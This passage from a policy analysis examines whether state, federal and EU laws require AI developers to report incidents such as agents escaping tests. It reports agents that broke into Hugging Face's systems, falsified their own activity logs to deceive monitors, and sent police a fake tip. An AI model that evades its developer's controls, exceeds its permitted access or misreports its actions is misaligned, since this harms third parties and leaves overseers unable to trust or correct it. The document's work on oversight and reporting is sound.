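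Officials' actions over the next eight days suggest that they did not think a binding rule was yet in place. On 15 October the task force assigned Emil Michael to design a reporting process, and the next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, as Hoefer recounts. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, said in a television interview that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". He cited the visa forms as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. Officials would not need to consider this if companies already had to report.

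Clayton also said that developers cannot blame an agent's independence. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites. Criminal law may not support that position. In Pennsylvania, for example, it is a misdemeanour to knowingly give police false information, but the offence applies to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out. A prosecutor would have to find someone at Anthropic who knew about the tip when the model sent it, and the company says it found out ten weeks later.

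Companies that remembered the June export controls may have complied anyway out of fear of the White House, and a warning sent for that reason helps a victim as much as one the law requires.

The task force may recommend something firmer. Stan counts its 120-day deadline from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter. That would make the recommendations due on 12 February 2027, whereas counting from Trump's announcement would make them due on 1 February. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

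### Journalists, researchers and employees

The press first revealed some of these events and forced the release of more detail about others. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. *The New York Times* was the first outlet to report the visa applications, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

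But reporters depend on somebody talking to them, and a company can decline. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack at a round table, saying that the investigation was still going on. Outside researchers can sometimes find evidence without anybody's cooperation. The Insider reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents it believed were linked to OpenAI.

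Employees know far more than either group. The best-known employee warning in this period came from Jacob Coxon, who spoke about the risk of human extinction when he resigned from Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Within days, a top Pentagon official publicly disputed the warning, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Officials had been much slower to comment publicly on the substance of Anthropic's claims for Mythos. But Coxon's warning, as reported, was a forecast about the technology and did not give the public the facts of a particular incident.

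Federal law gives only patchy protection to employees who reveal an incident. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court extended that protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors, which might help employees of a testing firm. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report breaches of securities law to the SEC, and allows the SEC to reward them.

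These laws were written to expose fraud. An engineer who reports that an agent has escaped may be reporting something that no federal law prohibited or required the company to disclose. To be protected, the engineer would then have to connect the escape to, for example, a misleading statement to investors. Going to a newspaper is even riskier. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to the press.

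Companies can choose to share information with outside investigators. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with the investigators and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, a wider remit than OpenAI gave its reviewers. The agreement covers only the break-ins and initially lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension.

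## What do state and European laws already require developers to report?

California has required frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois will begin in January 2027, and the European Union imposes a broader reporting duty. The Hugging Face attack, the best-known case of 2026, shows how far these laws differ. A California official said that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office.

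### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Many of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

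Most of the Act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
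- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and addresses these risks and how it responds to incidents. The framework must cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The company chooses what to commit to in the framework, but the Act requires it to keep those commitments. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

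A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report mainly describes the model, including its languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all the required information.

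Under the Act, a developer releases a model when it gives the model to a third party to use, so a restricted launch such as Project Glasswing would probably count. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count, and neither does deploying it internally.

### What California learns in confidence

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which handles California's disaster response, receives two kinds of confidential report through an online portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

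The first is about internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. No federal law gives officials comparable information about models the public cannot yet use.

However, the Act does not specify what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that tying a reporting duty to assessments with no minimum content gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. They also criticise state laws that limit how officials can share what they learn about internal use. SB 53 expressly lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but that permission does not mention the internal-use summaries, which may be more useful for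 national security than the incident reports.

Second, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use.

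The Act does not require the developer to tell the victim. If the breach of Australia's Medicare portal had qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have complied by reporting it to California without telling Australia. The public would also learn little, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

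Only the state's attorney general can sue for breaches of these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or who report a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but the Act does not protect leaks to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

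If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but the Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press objects that this leaves out thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners. An engineer outside those roles who notices an agent on the open internet might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not warnings about dangers that break no law.

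### Is a break-in that injures nobody reportable?

Suppose the agent from the earlier example escapes from a hacking test and breaks into another company's servers, where it copies some files but hurts nobody. Under SB 53, the break-in is reportable only if it fits at least one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The agent took another company's files, not a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured.

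The second is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The Act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, but the harm would have to meet the definition's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a few files would fall far short of that. Even if the developer's shares lost billions in value on the news, that loss would not count, because the Act excludes losses in the value of equity.

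The third, loss of control of a frontier model, also applies only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the phrase seems to describe the example.

The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that escapes simply by exploiting a software flaw has subverted a control, but it has not obviously deceived anyone. On the facts of the example alone, the developer probably does not have to report the escape to California.

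The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked it against each part of the fourth category and found every part uncertain. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for deception tests arguably did not apply. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove, because the attack did limited damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

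Later evidence strengthened the case on deception. The outside investigation published on 26 August found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and this is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors those logs. On catastrophic risk, California could argue that hundreds of agents had evaded their developer's control and then joined an unsupervised cyberattack, which are two of the routes to catastrophe in the Act. OpenAI could reply that the Act requires evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and that stealing the answers to a test is not such evidence. Both readings are reasonable, and no court has ruled on the question.

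### How California has read its own law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about the falsified logs 16 days later. His office has since kept to a narrow reading of the law, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This fairly describes the Act's purpose but does not settle whether the attack met the fourth category. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports more broadly that the summer's incidents did not trigger the law.

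At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because of confidentiality, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that filed no reports had nothing to report or failed to report something.

The duty to follow a published framework may be easier to enforce than the duty to report incidents, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. The watchdog group the Midas Project tried this in February. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI disputed the claim. Companies can word their frameworks loosely, so such disputes may depend on what the company meant.

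The same duty could apply to the Hugging Face attack even if no incident report was due. OpenAI's framework had to cover the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use, and failing to follow that framework would be a violation even if no one was hurt.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack and sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The suit could be the first real test of SB 53 if Bonta relies on that law, but he could also use other state laws.

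### The proposals to lower the threshold

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. Such monitoring would address slow detection, the main cause of delay in Anthropic's cases, but a duty to monitor does not by itself require a company to tell anyone what it finds.

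On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told state agencies to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those recently reported. He presumably thought the existing definition did not cover them.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order an emergency shutdown of a model. These changes would require legislation, and the legislature was not due back until 7 December.

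The shorter deadline would have made little difference without the wider definition, because under Cal OES's reading the 15-day reporting period never began. But the wider definition could cause problems, because agents misbehave constantly in tests and an office that received a report of every attempted escape might miss the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports for most events and urgent notice only for the few that need an immediate response.

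### New York gave up a broader definition

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 fitted the 2026 incidents much better. According to Mondaq, it defined a "safety incident" as any critical harm, or an event suggesting that a model could cause one. One example was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had happened.

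An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers on its own initiative is behaving in this way. The developer could still have argued that the break-in did not suggest a risk of critical harm, since the bill also used that term for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. But the bill did not require the agent to have deceived anyone, so the developer would probably have had to report the break-in.

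Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Arnold and Llerena say that New York, Illinois and California now use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York therefore narrowed its definition a few months before the incidents that the earlier wording would have covered.

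The 72-hour deadline remains but may start later. In her signing memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described it as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether its agent was "deceptive" might therefore still have 72 hours after that to report the incident.

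New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The amendment replaced the computing test for "large" developers with a revenue test like California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

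Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315, so it would probably not receive a report of the example either. But from 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which the other two states do not require. An auditor with access to test records might find a break-in that the company had missed or decided not to report.

### California's new laws on auditors

In September 2026, California adopted AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must have no interest that could impair their objectivity and may not review their own earlier work. Their reports must describe any deficiencies, how to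 fix them and the limits of the audit.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers have some incentive to use one, because if somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Newsom's September order moved up the timetable, so the state must publish the approval criteria by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry by 1 December 2027.

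Neither law adds to what developers must report about incidents, but they could make later reporting rules more reliable, because the White House Accord and Illinois's law both depend on auditors, and few qualified ones exist. Auditors may also hesitate to offend the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The November recommendations suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies to avoid this pressure.

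### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The duties apply to American developers that offer such models in Europe.

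These developers must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This last category might apply if the agent in the example had copied personal data. An incident can qualify with far less harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

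A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more precise deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to show that they comply.

Under the code, a company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The category for cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks, so the code fits the example far better than SB 53 does.

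| Rule | Would the example be reportable? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Probably | 72 hours from learning of it or having reason to believe it happened |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Probably not | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the breach was serious | Five days from learning of the model's involvement |

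European law is also hard to apply to an escape during testing. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but under the Commission's guidelines, the duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout a model's life, including its development. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI reported the attack anyway, and the AI Office judged the report insufficient.

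The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The AI Office's investigation into OpenAI is an early test of these powers and lets European officials ask about the warnings of May and June.

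### What Americans can learn from European filings

Americans will not be able to read most of what American companies report to EU officials. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and incident reports are not public. Americans may learn that an investigation exists, and its outcome if the European Commission publishes a decision.

The US government could receive reports from Europe that American law doesn't require American companies to file at home. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with it. The United States would first need to sign such an agreement and have a regulator to receive the information.

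The European rules can also help the public indirectly. Once a company has reported an incident to EU regulators, it has less to gain from withholding the basic facts elsewhere, and contradicting its report in public would be risky.

### The attempt to displace state law

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and IAPP called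 it the first major state AI law to pass despite the order.

The order cannot override a state law by itself, because only federal statutes, treaties and rules that agencies make under authority from Congress can do that. There is no federal statute on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with, so each part of the order has to rely on some other legal authority.

The Justice Department could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig farming that mostly affected farmers in other states (National Pork Producers Council v. Ross). SB 53 similarly applies to developers wherever they are based and does not favour those in California.

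A free speech challenge would have better prospects, at least against the published documents. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated controversial content. Developers could object in the same way to publishing their views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that reporting safety test results is closer to disclosing facts about a product than to stating a political opinion. The free speech argument is weaker against confidential incident reports, which only officials read.

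The broadband threat has a different problem, which is that Congress created the grants and set their conditions, and courts generally do not let the executive branch add new ones without Congress's permission. The FCC's authority is also limited. In Mozilla v. FCC (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not block state rules on internet service in an area where it had given up its own power to regulate. The commission's power over AI models is even more doubtful, because Congress has never clearly given it any.

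There is no sign that the Justice Department had sued over SB 53 by early December 2026. When the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026) in November, California was still working out how to apply the law, including how officials should sort incident reports. The threat of a lawsuit may still have influenced states considering new bills, since defending against even a weak one is expensive.

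### One national standard, or a weaker one

Companies have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws because they would add a state system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws but asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, agree that states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats.

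The complaint about conflicting rules is less convincing for incident reports, because the three states use the same definition. A developer could write one report and send it to all three by the earliest deadline. If California lowers its threshold and the others do not, a developer could still avoid most of the extra work by applying California's test everywhere.

Supporters of national rules disagree about whether SB 53 is good enough to copy. Its author, Scott Wiener, said in February that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued the opposite in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), saying that California would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney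 general's suspicions to find out whether companies were complying. The summer's events support the group, because the facts about Hugging Face came from the two companies and outside researchers, and state officials then held a hearing about them. Copying SB 53 into federal law while overriding state laws would therefore preserve the gap and stop California from closing it.

Congress could also set a national reporting standard without overriding the states. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The RAISE Act lets New York's new office approve federal alternatives too, according to Davis Polk. A developer that chose the federal route in California would no longer have to file separately there, but breaking the federal standard would count as breaking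 SB 53, even if the standard were otherwise voluntary guidance. Developers that want a single enforcer as well as a single set of reporting rules would still have a reason to ask Congress to preempt state law.

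## What would a federal reporting law need to cover?

A federal reporting law would have to specify which developers report, what they report and how soon, who receives and checks the reports, and what the public can read. A mistake on one of these points can make the others ineffective. California's law has a deadline, an office to receive reports and a penalty, but state officials read its definition of an incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack fell outside it.

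Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices faced most of these choices decades ago. AI researchers often study nuclear power and aviation for ideas about reporting accidents and near misses, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

### Reporting rules for reactors, aircraft and medical devices

A company that runs a nuclear reactor must report serious events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within hours, under a rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) titled *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The company has one hour after declaring an emergency, four hours after starting a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require, and eight hours for less urgent problems, such as a fault that could have stopped the reactor from shutting down safely. As the event develops, it must also report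 any "plant behavior that is not understood".

The rule titled *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. The report must state the cause, if known, and describe how staff found the fault, the safety consequences, planned corrections and any similar events at the plant. It must also name somebody at the company who can answer questions.

Many of these events harm nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a Connecticut utility that notified the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment, a backup barrier against radiation leaks, had not worked for eight hours.

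Under one of aviation's two separate reporting systems, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents (49 CFR 830.5). The serious incidents include in-flight fires and some near-collisions that a pilot avoided only by obeying an automatic warning. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders.

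Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report lesser mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so staff do not have to report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

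Medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. If a manufacturer needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it has five working days to report. Hospitals must separately report such deaths, so the FDA does not depend only on the manufacturer.

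These rules suit machines that stay where their owners can find them. An operator can shut down a faulty reactor, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of one type. But Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw a model once its developer releases the weights, and the same is true of stolen weights. A report made after the copies have spread can warn people but cannot contain the danger, so developers need to report dangerous capabilities before release.

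The NRC also approves a plant's operating limits, which gives it a standard for deciding what is abnormal, but no agency approves such limits for a frontier model. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own safety framework, which the developer can rewrite.

### Which developers to cover

Computing power is an easy test to apply because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. A revenue test covers companies that can afford to comply but misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but not a small team that cheaply modifies a powerful open model.

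In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a federal law covering developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both keeps small companies out, but it also lets a developer avoid coverage by staying below either threshold. ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually switch to a test of capability.

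Capability is closest to what officials need to know, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and a developer could avoid coverage by not testing. A law could solve this by using spending or computing power to decide who must test models and report regularly. Any other developer would have to report only if it learned that its model had passed a published danger threshold.

The objection that thresholds become outdated is partly right. Capability tests have the same problem, and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* warns that evaluation methods become outdated within months. Congress could let an agency update the thresholds by rule, within limits set by statute, but they would still miss some dangerous models that appear between updates.

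Another objection is that large companies gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This objection is weak against a reporting law that covers only the largest developers, as Anthropic recommends. The paperwork for BIS's 2024 scheme would have been a negligible cost for companies that each spend $100 million on training. The objection is stronger against compulsory audits and licences, which cost more, and against letting the biggest companies write the technical standards.

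A law limited to developers would also miss companies that run other people's models. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that broke their limits, finds that the reporting rules it reviews do not appear to cover these companies. The company hosting an open model may be the only one able to see what the model did, so *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* suggests that the host could be the one to notify the government.

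### What to report

Regular reports of dangerous capabilities, such as the ones BIS proposed in 2024, let officials see a trend before a model crosses a danger threshold. But a quarterly report may arrive months after an alarming test. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that defenders need as much time as possible before news of a capability becomes public or leaks. A law could require both regular reports and quick notice when a result crosses a threshold. ARI would make each developer say in its safety framework when it will notify the government, and federal minimum standards would prevent developers from setting the threshold too high.

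A federal law could require developers to disclose internal deployments either in system cards or in a separate report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that system cards are more convenient for developers but may omit models used for continuing research if no release depends on them. A separate report on a fixed schedule would cover models that never go on sale.

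A federal reporting law would need to say whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that most official definitions require actual harm, while public databases of AI incidents often include near misses. If the law requires harm, officials may learn of a weakness only after it has hurt someone. A better definition would cover what the model did, such as entering someone else's system without permission or evading its developer's controls, even if it caused no harm.

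Near misses matter because the publicly known cases are a biased sample. *Deviant Machines* reports that data from Transluce moved the date of the earliest known agent activity in its record from May 2026 back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. It argues that a reporting system should count both failures and the cases that developers contained. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

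A reporting law risks producing too many trivial reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges the danger of reporting fatigue, and the nuclear industry offers a precedent. In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC reduced reporting of events with "little or no safety significance" and kept reports of events that might need its attention. An AI law could start by requiring quarterly counts of contained escapes and descriptions of the serious ones, then let the agency drop categories that prove useless.

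Developers would also need to count incidents the same way. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. One developer might report the Hugging Face attack as a single incident, while another might count each of the hundreds of agents that took part as a separate one.

A developer should report the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. The thief can run the model without its safeguards, and other developers may be vulnerable to the same method. If developers report a theft only after it causes an injury, as California's law allows, police would lose the short period in which they might still stop the weights from spreading.

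The deadlines in this table are suggestions based on the practice of other industries, and do not come from any bill.

| What the developer reports | Possible deadline | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, or an agent still active in somebody else's system | A few hours | The damage spreads while the company investigates. |
| A break-in that has ended, or a test result above a danger threshold | One day | Victims and software makers have no time to defend themselves. |
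| Internal deployment | Every three months | Officials know only about models on sale. |
| Contained near misses | Every three months | Officials see only the failures that became public. |
| Use of AI to build AI | Every three months, with prompt notice of major changes | Models improve faster than officials can revise the rules. |

### The use of AI to build AI

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If this speeds up research enough, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can write tests for them. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs. They also warn that AI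 research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could influence later models.

In October 2026 ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). ARI's August blueprint had already described one way to do this, based on the reports that listed companies send to the SEC. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a major change in how much of their research was automated.

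The blueprint relies on figures that others could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examined. Developers' estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also have to report whether supervisors could still intervene before AI-written work entered the research process, and whether they had enough time and information to judge that work.

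ARI gives three reasons for treating this subject separately. Automated research could worsen every other danger, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and companies now hold the evidence about whether AI can rapidly improve itself and have reasons to keep it private.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, want much of the same information, but they would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management and encourage companies to publish the rest voluntarily. They consider the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing manageable, though they would hold back some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs.

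The voluntary approach protects trade secrets better, but each company can choose the measure that suits it and stop publishing when the figures become awkward. Confidential filings under ARI's plan would give officials comparable figures without showing rivals how a company divides its computing power. The four-day notice is the weakest part of the plan, because a "material" change in automation is much harder to recognise than a break-in. The agency would rely mainly on the quarterly figures until it had enough of them to define a material change.

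### When the deadline starts

A law could start the reporting deadline when the event happens, when the company discovers it, or when the company confirms what happened. The NRC starts its shortest deadlines at the event, which works because control-room staff watch a reactor constantly. AI developers in 2026 sometimes took months to notice what their agents had done, so they would often have missed such a deadline before they knew it had started.

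A deadline that runs from confirmation reduces false alarms but lets a company delay reporting by continuing to investigate. Discovery is a better starting point if the law defines it strictly. The FDA generally treats a device maker as aware of a reportable event once any employee is aware of it. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have delayed its report until its leaders understood what staff saw on 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission. If the law had required companies to report such an escape within a day, officials would have heard about it six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

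The strict rule would produce some mistaken reports, so first notices should be short and easy to correct. The law should not punish companies for honest errors.

If the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, the company can benefit from not looking for incidents. Fear of lawsuits strengthens that incentive, because a developer that finds a break-in creates evidence against itself. This is one of the most serious objections to mandatory reporting.

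A federal law would need to protect companies that report a problem without excusing the conduct behind it. Device makers can tell the FDA about an injury without admitting that their product caused it, and under ARI's plan no developer would face a penalty just for making a truthful disclosure. Aviation's waiver is more generous, but it is meant for individuals who make accidental mistakes. Extending it to a whole company could excuse careless testing that harmed thousands of people.

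A law should also require developers to monitor their agents and keep records, so that a company cannot avoid its duties by staying ignorant. The NRC's rules require a plant to report events it discovers up to three years after they happen. Automated monitoring will still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Employees and outsiders also need a way to report problems.

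These measures reduce the liability problem but do not remove it. Victims could still sue, and they would learn from the notification whom to sue. Congress could bar those lawsuits, but then victims would bear the harm from the developer's mistakes without compensation.

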